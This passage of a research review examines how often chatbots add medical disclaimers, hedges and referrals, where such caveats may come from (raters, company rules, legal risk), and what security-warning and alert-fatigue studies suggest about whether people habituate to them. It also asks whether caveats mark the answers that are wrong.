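If the first result holds for referrals, adding one doesn't lower an answer's score, but it doesn't make the answer look more responsible either. That would explain why training leaves referrals in place, but not why it would add them. The second result is some evidence against the idea that general disclaimers are harmless, but it groups "as an AI" with phrases such as "I cannot help", and people have an obvious reason to mark down a refusal. The list of cautious phrases is also so broad that it includes "risk" and "safety", which an answer about ladders might contain without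 any caveat. The analysis didn't count answer-level hedges, so it can't compare them with the other two kinds.

A proper test would show raters four versions of the same answer: plain, with a hedge, with a referral and with a general disclaimer. To test reward models, researchers would only need to change Fein and colleagues' method to add "Please check this with a pharmacist" instead of "I'm not entirely sure".

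## Whether caveats come from raters, company rules or legal risk

Raters work from guidelines that a company writes, and customers and courts can hold the company responsible if its model's advice causes harm. A caveat could therefore come from raters' tastes, a company rule or fear of a lawsuit. Medical disclaimers are the best place to look for the source, because researchers have counted them in answers from many companies' models.

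### How the disclaimers disappeared

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models from five companies on 500 health questions, each asked three times. Patients often type such questions into search engines and symptom checkers. The set had 100 questions on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health, and test results.

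The study counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or that the answer couldn't replace professional advice. It didn't count referrals such as "I suggest you consult your physician."

| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
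| 2024 | nine models from five companies | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The years are the models' release years. Sharma and colleagues ran every test between February and April 2025, so the figure for 2022 shows how one model from that year behaved three years later.

The averages also cover different companies from year to year. OpenAI is the only company with a model in every row, and its rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 7.3% for Claude 3 Opus and 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If all nine models count equally, as they do in the other rows, these three account for nearly all of the 2024 average, and the other six, including GPT-4o, must have given almost no disclaimers. This looks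 more like most companies having dropped the disclaimer by 2024, with Google the exception, than like a steady decline.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models that can read images, on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the paper's own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave a disclaimer on 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives roughly 10%, so disclaimers still fell overall, but mostly not in Google's models.

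In the image results, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a disclaimer on mammograms 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces, which bypass the chat app and any instructions it adds, so the model itself probably changed within those six months.

Disclaimers may have become less common because better models need fewer of them. Among the image models, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models were both more accurate and less likely to give disclaimers, so something else that changed over the same period could explain the correlation. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the fall to a particular cause because the companies don't publish how their safety features work.

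### Referrals stayed

Chatbots were still sending people to the doctor, though the headline figure alone might suggest otherwise. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real questions from online medical services to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the patient to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse.

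Sharma and colleagues found that Grok 3's answers no longer included any disclaimers that it wasn't a doctor, but Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers contained an explicit or urgent referral to a doctor.

Reis and colleagues tested whether referrals follow the patient's needs. A doctor and a psychologist sorted the questions by urgency, and then GPT-4o graded each answer on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer through a general disclaimer and a conditional referral to "seek medical attention immediately". All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions. GPT-4o, for example, mostly gave an ordinary referral in mild or intermediate cases and shifted towards urgent referrals in serious ones.

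So the strength of a referral carries information. Whether there is a referral carries very little. The two human graders judged that 77 of the questions needed only self-care or could wait, which makes 308 answers across the four models. Only 27 answers in the whole study lacked a referral, so at least 91% of the answers to these mild cases contained one. (The scale records only the strongest element in each answer. An answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counts as a referral, so the study can't show how common disclaimers were.)

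### From under 2% to 91%

In the fullest recent count, *Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues tested 41 models from eight developers on 19 short mental-health cases. They wrote each case in three versions: a clinician's note about a patient, a relative's description and a message from the person affected. They paired each version with five different requests for a recommendation, and each model answered each resulting prompt three times, for 35,055 answers in all.

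A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked each answer and found that 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. The 85% figure may be somewhat high, because in a sample that people also checked, they found a referral in 74% of answers and GPT-5.6 Luna found one in 85%. People often disagreed about what counts as a referral, but agreed much more about disclaimers.

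Hardly any of the 41 models were close to the 11% average. Twenty-one gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern by developer or generation. The table compares each developer's oldest and newest tested models, counting only answers to people who described their own symptoms.

| Developer | Oldest → newest model tested | Disclaimer | Referral |
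|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Fable 5 | 2% → 2% | 95% → 99% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% → 0% | 94% → 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62% → 1% | 94% → 93% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 → Grok 4.6 | 56% → 40% | 98% → 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 → Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2% → 1% | 96% → 76% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B → Qwen 3.8 Max | 8% → 4% | 99% → 100% |
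| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash → DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24% → 28% | 98% → 99% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 27% → 1% | 99% → 95% |

Alibaba's disclaimer rate varied the most, but its row shows only the two endpoints. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Plus, which came between them, had rates of 91% and 51%. Referrals barely changed as the disclaimer rate rose and fell.

Disclaimers also seem to have come back at xAI and Google. Grok 3 gave none in Sharma's tests and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1% of answers, but in the newer audit their successors, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave them to more than half of the people asking for themselves. Comparing the two studies is risky because they asked different questions and counted disclaimers differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is in both, gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health in Sharma's tests, but only 12% to 24% of the time to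 patients and relatives in the audit. If the audit tends to find fewer disclaimers, though, the differences in method are less likely to explain the rise at xAI and Google.

### Who is asking

Models referred patients and relatives to a professional in 95% of answers, and clinicians in 66%. Disclaimers fell from 14% to 6%. All 41 models referred clinicians less often, which makes sense because a psychiatrist asking about a patient is already the kind of professional a model would recommend.

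The cases weren't perfectly matched, though. The clinician's version always named the diagnosis where there was one, while the other two usually just described symptoms, so some of the extra referrals could be a reasonable response to not knowing what was wrong.

The rest of the answer changed too. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the US for binge-eating disorder. Asked simply what they would recommend, models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When models mentioned the drug, they included a dose 29% of the time for clinicians and less than 2% of the time for patients and relatives. They referred patients and relatives to a prescriber in 72% of mentions. These answers often gave a referral where a clinician would have received information, a drawback of caution that counting caveats misses.

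### What raters' tastes can explain

Caveat rates differ across companies and have changed over time. If raters everywhere had the same unchanging taste, and every company trained on it equally hard, the rates should be similar and steady. This doesn't rule raters out, because training exaggerates small preferences.

Suppose one company's raters prefer the answer with a disclaimer 60% of the time and another's prefer it 40% of the time. Both models start by adding a disclaimer to half their answers. With the illustrative β of 0.1 used earlier, after training to the optimum, the first model would add a disclaimer to about 98% of its answers and the second to about 2%. Slightly different groups of raters could, in principle, produce a gap as large as the one between Qwen 3.5 Plus and most other models.

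If raters mildly dislike disclaimers and a company trains harder on their choices with each release, disclaimers will keep getting rarer even if raters' preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues analysed ratings from late 2023 in which answers with more refusals and disclaimers scored lower, which is compatible with this explanation.

The comeback at Google and xAI and Alibaba's rise to 91% and return to 4% are harder to explain this way. They need a cause that can reverse between one release and the next, such as a new set of raters, a new rubric or a rule. The counts can't identify the cause, but they can help narrow the search. Referrals are nearly universal across eight competing developers, which suggests a shared cause. The causes of disclaimers seem more particular to a company or a release, since their use varies greatly even within one developer.

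The shared cause may be the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. Much of it resembles health websites written for the public, which often advise readers to see a doctor. No study here has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to count how often base models, which have only learned to predict text, refer users to a doctor.

### Company rules

Rules and raters overlap, because a company can apply its rules by telling raters or an LLM judge what to reward. In the clearest documented case, Anthropic switched from crowdworkers to written principles in 2022, which almost eliminated its models' evasive answers. Nobody outside the companies has seen the equivalent instructions for medical disclaimers.

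OpenAI publishes a general rulebook, the Model Spec, for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, goes through the February 2025 version, whose rules include "Express uncertainty" and "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The second rule could plausibly explain why some answers describe a drug but leave the dose to a prescriber. But models from all eight developers referred patients more often than they referred clinicians, so OpenAI's rule can't be the whole explanation.

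In that version, OpenAI (2025) justifies the first rule by saying that expressing uncertainty is one of several ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with giving users what they need "to make their own informed decisions". The October version (OpenAI, 2025) keeps this reasoning and also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Legal risk is therefore a documented reason for having the rulebook, but no document connects it to a particular disclaimer.

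The rules that came out in February 2025 cannot explain why GPT-4o stopped giving disclaimers on mammograms, because the May 2024 version had already mostly stopped and the November version had stopped altogether. An earlier edition of the Spec existed in 2024 and might have contributed.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the document was reorganised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The revision also drops most of the detailed guidance on style. An August update, recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and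 limits".

A stock disclaimer is a poor way to follow rules like these because it doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. If OpenAI trained its models to follow its own rules closely, they would probably express more doubt about particular claims and not return to the boilerplate.

There are reasons not to expect a sudden change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, also points to OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The November audit can't settle the matter, because its newest OpenAI models belong to the GPT-5.6 family, which was already reaching ChatGPT users in July.

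### Competition for users

Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies competing for users may be dropping disclaimers to win trust. Without disclaimers, he said, people will worry less about false medical advice. "It's increasing the usage," he said.

His guess is reasonable, but he took no part in Sharma's study and offers no evidence from inside a company. The guess also doesn't easily explain why referrals survived at every company in the audit. A company that wanted patients to rely on its chatbot would have at least as much reason to remove "please see your doctor", which sends the user elsewhere, as to remove "I am not a doctor". Perhaps users find referrals less irritating, or companies would find it harder to defend removing them after something went wrong.

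The premise is also doubtful, because removing a disclaimer can only increase trust if the disclaimer was reducing it, and the short ChatGPT warning in Spearing's experiment produced no detectable change in trust. A company might still believe, without having checked, that disclaimers put people off.

### What a disclaimer protects

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 13.7% on emergencies and 0.3% on the safety and interactions of medicines, such as ibuprofen with lisinopril. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect if lawyers decided where disclaimers go, since they would want them wherever a wrong answer could do serious harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may have focused their policies on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimated the liability attached to drugs. In the 2026 audit, requests about medication drew the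 most disclaimers, at 21%. That fits the legal explanation better, although all of those requests also concerned mental health.

AI models gave more disclaimers when an image showed something serious. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, gave one on 52% of the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. This pattern could equally reflect concern about legal risk or concern for patients.

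A disclaimer can serve a legal purpose without appearing in the answer. Flathers and colleagues point out that companies' terms of use limit medical advice and notices inside the apps warn people against basing medical decisions on the answers. When OpenAI released versions of its models set up for healthcare in November 2026, the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), included the sentence "These configurations do not replace professional medical judgment". All three counts of medical caveats used the programming interfaces, so they couldn't have included a line under the chat window or a clause in the terms of use. Companies may have become less worried about liability, or they may have moved the warnings out of the answers.

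It is unclear how much legal protection such a warning gives, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that it "appears limited". Their main example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

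The second part of that ruling matters more for caveats. A disclaimer that asks people to check important information assumes that making the truth available is enough, and that a customer who doesn't look bears the risk. Air Canada lost even though the correct information was available on another page. The tribunal might have treated a warning attached to the chatbot's answer differently, so although the case shows that a company can't disown its chatbot, it doesn't show that an explicit disclaimer is worthless.

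In the cases about lawyers who filed citations invented by AI, the courts instead held the user responsible and, according to Blanchard and colleagues, did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. But a patient, unlike a lawyer, has no professional duty to check. Neither line of cases settles who would be responsible if a general chatbot gave the person with the sore back bad advice, told them to ask a pharmacist, and they followed the bad advice.

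Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. This could explain why chatbots say "I am an AI", at least in Europe, but that disclosure is different from a warning that an answer may be wrong.

A cautious lawyer could recommend a disclaimer even if it might not help in court, because adding a sentence costs the company almost nothing. A legal motive is therefore plausible for almost any disclaimer, but nearly impossible to confirm without the company's own records.

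## Whether the effect survives repetition and ordinary use

A disclaimer is cheap for the company to add, but it may leave users worse off if seeing it under every answer teaches them to stop reading it. OpenAI raised a similar worry about GPT-4's hedges in 2023. The crowdworker experiments that found benefits from caveats were too short to show whether this happens. Most of the evidence on warnings that people see for days or weeks comes from computer security.

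Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. In rough terms, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a warning when someone first sees it, then responds less to later warnings that match the model, without the person deciding to ignore anything. Unlike a tired person, who responds less to everything, a habituated person still responds strongly to something new.

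### What repetition does to attention

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for habituation to warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Their 2015 paper, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

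In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) followed the decline for longer. Their 22 participants saw 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software, each six times, in random order. Activity in visual areas was still falling at the sixth showing, while activity rose in regions that researchers associate with mind-wandering. Tiredness can't explain the decline, because in almost every region, screenshots that appeared only once drew a stronger response than the last showing of the repeated images.

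The warnings got a stronger response than screenshots of Word and Excel in some brain regions, including one linked to fear. But the response there faded about as fast for the warnings as for the screenshots, so the warnings' serious look didn't prevent habituation.

Eye movements provide a second measure, because people look around a picture less when they have seen it before. Vance's team recorded both eye movements and brain activity in 15 people, who lay in a scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Twenty warnings always looked the same and appeared four times a day. Another 20 changed each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. (The researchers call these polymorphic warnings.)

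People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 by the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about 0.25 with each further showing, or 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. Overnight it rose by 0.37, about half of the day's drop. Brain activity also recovered overnight at first, but by the fifth day the recovery was no longer significant.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in eye movements by about a third within a day and by about a fifth over the week. It didn't detectably improve the overnight recovery.

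Looking at a warning for less time isn't necessarily a problem, though. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (Zaaba, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 over three exposures. Someone who has already read a warning may recognise it in two seconds and still do the safe thing every time, so these results matter for caveats only if people also become less likely to act safely.

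### Three weeks of risky apps

To test behaviour, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment outside the laboratory. They asked students to install and rank three Android apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four were forbidden: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these before they started.

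The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. About a third of the warnings were for apps that requested a forbidden permission, and the researchers counted how often students refused those apps.

| Appearance of the warning | Risky apps refused at the start | After three weeks | Change in the odds of refusing, per warning seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% | −2.7% |
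| Different each time | 87% | 76% | −1.2% |

Each warning lowered the odds of refusing by 2.7%, and a student who saw 4.74 warnings a day had seen about 71 by the end. Compounded over that many warnings, the drop cuts the odds of refusing from about 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, a refusal rate of 54%.

The students still remembered the rules and cared about them when the experiment ended. They rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones.

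After a break of a day or more, the odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high, although this result was significant only in a one-sided test.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad ever happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of the group whose warnings kept changing, yet that group stayed much more careful. Their reply addresses the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, but not the 11 points that the group with changing warnings also lost. That loss could come from false alarms, leftover habituation or boredom with the task. Students who refused an app also had to find another one to review, so those in a hurry had a reason to click through.

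The text of the warnings that "always looked the same" still varied, because the list of permissions changed from app to app, and students habituated anyway. Language models rarely word a referral exactly the same way twice, but if this result carries over to AI caveats, rewording alone won't keep people reading.

### Messages that look alike

People can also habituate to a warning they have never seen if it resembles something they routinely dismiss, which researchers call generalisation. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small Firefox-style box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it.

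Half the participants saw a security warning after their first picture, before any score box had appeared, and the other half saw it after dismissing 14 score boxes. The table shows how many people clicked through each kind of warning, as calculated from the odds in the paper.

| Security warning | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through, no score boxes first | Clicked through, after 14 score boxes |
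|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | closest | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser extension | close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | low | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program to the computer | low | 3% | 3% |

Dismissing a harmless box 14 times nearly doubled the share of people who let a website have their location. The increase for browser extensions was significant only in a one-sided test, and the other two changes were not significant. Participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning dismissed it no faster after 14 boxes than after none, which again makes tiredness an unlikely explanation.

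The evidence that dissimilar warnings escape the effect is weaker. So few people clicked through the warning about saving a program that the data are compatible with anything from a sevenfold fall in the odds to a sevenfold rise. The warnings also differed in both their appearance and the response they required. But a later paper with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two in the field, in which making warnings look different or require a different response reduced the carry-over. It also proposes that the carry-over can happen even when people can consciously tell the two kinds of message apart.

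If text works the same way, routine caveats could do harm by making users more likely to ignore useful ones. Suppose a chatbot has told someone to consult a professional after a hundred ordinary questions. When it then warns that three days of ibuprofen might be unsafe with lisinopril, the warning appears in the same typeface and place as the previous hundred, and in much the same words. None of the experiments described so far tested this with chatbot answers, and the security studies varied the look of on-screen boxes, which is a much stronger visual cue than wording.

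### Browser warnings that people heed

Repetition doesn't always make people ignore warnings, since people who browse the web every day still heed many of them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome collected from ordinary users on more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when something is wrong with a site's encrypted connection.

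Chrome's SSL warning was the exception, and users clicked through it 70.2% of the time. The researchers, quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013), suggest that either people were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was showing too many invalid ones, "possibly causing warning fatigue". They also found that users were least likely to heed the most common SSL error, as Kirwan and colleagues point out.

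These figures are more consistent with the laboratory results than they first appear. The field data average over millions of encounters and don't show how any one person's response changed. Most people rarely see a malware warning, so they have had little chance to habituate to it. A browser warning also covers the page and forces a choice, which keeps it more effective than a line of grey type can be.

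Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe option, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Such a large gain from redesigning the same warning suggests that habituation wasn't the only problem, though novelty could explain part of the gain.

People's existing beliefs about a site also affected whether they heeded a warning. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that users clicked through about a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings, but consistently heeded warnings about sites they hadn't visited before. Someone who has used a site for years without trouble has evidence against the warning. Similarly, someone who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot may discount its disclaimer even if they read it every time.

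### Alerts in the clinic

Medicine offers a useful comparison because clinicians get many software alerts, about drug interactions or overdue tests, and override most of them. People usually call this alert fatigue, but the term covers at least two problems. Clinicians could have too much to process in one visit, or they could be growing numb to an alert after seeing it repeatedly over months.

Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of workload from those of repeated alerts in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue…*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. The amount of work, such as the number of patients seen, made no detectable difference to how often clinicians accepted alerts. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for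 each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, which counts against simple habituation. A familiar reminder still gives the clinician new information when it concerns a new patient, but usually not when it is repeated for the same patient. On this evidence, clinicians stop responding when many alerts arrive together or contain nothing new, but they can keep responding to a familiar alert that is informative.

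The results may differ from those of the app experiment because the stakes and training were different, or because clinicians freely chose which reminders to accept. Either way, a general disclaimer is at a disadvantage because it never contains anything new.

### From security warnings to AI caveats

Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, summarise guidelines from Microsoft's usable-security team that say a warning should interrupt people only when they need to be involved, and should appear only if they can realistically make a better-informed choice. The caveat under a chat window doesn't interrupt anyone, and it appears whether or not there is a choice to make.

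This makes caveats hard to compare with security warnings. A line that demands no response is easier to ignore than a box that blocks the screen, so its effect might disappear sooner. But people may have paid it so little attention from the start that it never had much effect, in which case habituation isn't needed to explain why it has none now.

Chatbot users also accumulate exposures quickly. Someone who reads 20 answers a day has the disclaimer in view for 80 answers in four days, more than the number of warnings a typical student saw in three weeks of installing apps. Because the disclaimer is always there, a regular user gets no break from it longer than a night or a weekend.

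Answer-level hedges should keep more of their effect when repeated, at least if the model uses them sparingly and doesn't open every second answer with "I'm not sure, but". A hedge is part of the text that the user came to read, and it concerns something different each time, so it is more like a clinical reminder about a new patient than a repeated reminder.

None of the experiments on AI caveats described so far followed users over days or weeks, so they can't show whether a caveat's effect fades, or how quickly. ChatGPT's own warning, which many participants had probably seen before, had no detectable effect on the medical students or on Spearing's readers. Bo and colleagues' differently worded reminder helped on logic questions, though not with the jars. Habituation could explain this difference, but the tasks, participants and measures also differed, so the comparison is very weak evidence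 for it.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give people a chatbot for a month and randomly assign them to see a disclaimer on every answer, on a few answers, in a form that keeps changing, or not at all. They could plant the same number of errors in the first and last weeks and count how many of those errors people acted on. The group with no disclaimer would be essential because people also learn from experience how far to rely on a chatbot, and without that group researchers couldn't tell whether a change over the month came from the disclaimers or from experience.

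Even if a changing disclaimer kept people's attention, it might not improve their decisions. In the app experiment, the students knew exactly which permissions to refuse, so they mostly just had to pay attention. A general disclaimer doesn't identify what readers should reject.

### What people say after a caveat

Records of real conversations show what people type after a caveat when no researcher has set them a task, though they can't replace a month-long experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The conversations took place between 2023 and 2025, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Users had either shared them publicly or agreed to their collection.

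A language model classified a reply as checking if the user asked for a source or asked "Are you sure?", as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on. Of the 368,644 replies that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% were checks or challenges.

Biswas and Lin then searched the answers for certain kinds of wording and estimated how each kind related to the user's reply, controlling for topic, answer length, model and position in the conversation. In the table, a figure of 1.47 means the ratio of checking to accepting was 47% higher when the answer contained that kind of wording.

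| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Expression of confidence | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |

People did question answers with caveats more often. Starting from the overall rate of 28.7%, the figures for disclaimers would raise the share of questioned answers to somewhere between 37% and 40%. Those for uncertainty would raise it only to about 30%. (This is a rough conversion, because the overall rate already includes answers with caveats.)

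The apparent advantage of disclaimers over hedges, which is the reverse of what the security research would suggest, may not be caused by the caveats, because nobody assigned them at random. Models may add disclaimers to answers that are incomplete, contested or unhelpful, which users would question anyway. The figures for disclaimers look more like those for refusals than those for uncertainty, and both disclaimers and refusals were associated somewhat more with challenging an answer than with checking it. Some users may have been objecting to a cautious answer rather than wondering whether it was true, which would fit the low ratings for such answers in Chen and colleagues' data.

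Expressed uncertainty was the only feature that detectably shifted users' replies away from challenging the answer and towards checking it, and the shift was only 6%. It was larger, at 26%, in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users were slightly more likely to check an uncertain answer than a plain one and less likely to dispute it. This may be because someone fixing a computer can often act on "I'm not sure" at once, by running a command or supplying a missing detail.

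The records don't show what users do outside the chat. If the person with the sore back reads the referral, rings a pharmacist and then asks the chatbot about dinner, the reply counts as accepting or drops out of the analysis. If they close the window and ring the pharmacist, the exchange isn't in the data. The text of the answers also excludes the disclaimer under the chat window, so these results concern only caveats within the answers.

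The records also can't show habituation, because the analysis tracked conversations, not people. A typical ChatGPT conversation in the data had only two or three exchanges, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a disclaimer was a user's first or thousandth. Most of these users were presumably already used to caveats. If the disclaimer is even partly responsible for the higher rate of questioning that follows it, users haven't fully habituated, but the records can't separate the effect of the disclaimer from the effect of the answer itself.

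The wording of an answer was a poor predictor of what the user did next. Biswas and Lin tried to predict replies from the features of the answer alone and scored 0.551, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.592. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

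## Whether caveats mark the answers that are wrong

A caveat can help readers decide which answers to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, shows how much such a caveat can help.

Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers about medicines wrong. If it warns on every answer, an answer with a warning is still wrong 20% of the time. If it instead warns on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, 1,000 answers divide up like this:

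| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Without a warning | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Written as Bayes' rule, the first row is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.6$$

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Before anyone looks for a warning, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 4. A warning multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, which gives 6 to 4. The absence of a warning multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, which gives 1 to 9. A ritual caveat multiplies them by 1, which leaves them at 1 to 4.

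Even this fairly good system puts warnings on 80 right answers and misses 80 wrong ones. Someone who checks only the answers with warnings has 200 to check instead of 1,000, but can catch at most 120 of the 200 errors.

The meaning of a warning also depends on how often the system is wrong. If the chatbot improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, but it still warns on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, only about 11% of the answers with warnings are wrong, and the other warnings are false alarms. A model that gets more accurate therefore has to place its warnings more precisely to keep them as believable as before.

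Researchers often use a measure called AUROC to summarise how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer expresses more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. For a warning that is either present or absent, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the warning rate on wrong answers and the rate on right ones. It is 0.75 in this example and 0.5 for a ritual caveat.

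### Hedges on wrong moves only

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so their experiment couldn't show what well-placed hedges do. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of people solving a puzzle with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Only the person could see the target pattern, and only GPT-4.1 could see the 24 similar pieces. The person described a piece, such as a pink one with a spiral, and the model picked one, placed it and reported back.

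The raters were 210 crowdworkers in Britain, in five groups of 41 to 43. They played the person giving instructions, read each exchange up to GPT-4.1's reply, and chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Their choices didn't affect the recorded game, so the study measured intentions rather than behaviour in a live collaboration. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

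| What the group saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges placed by the model's own estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points (p = .049), which brought this group close to the people who could see the board.

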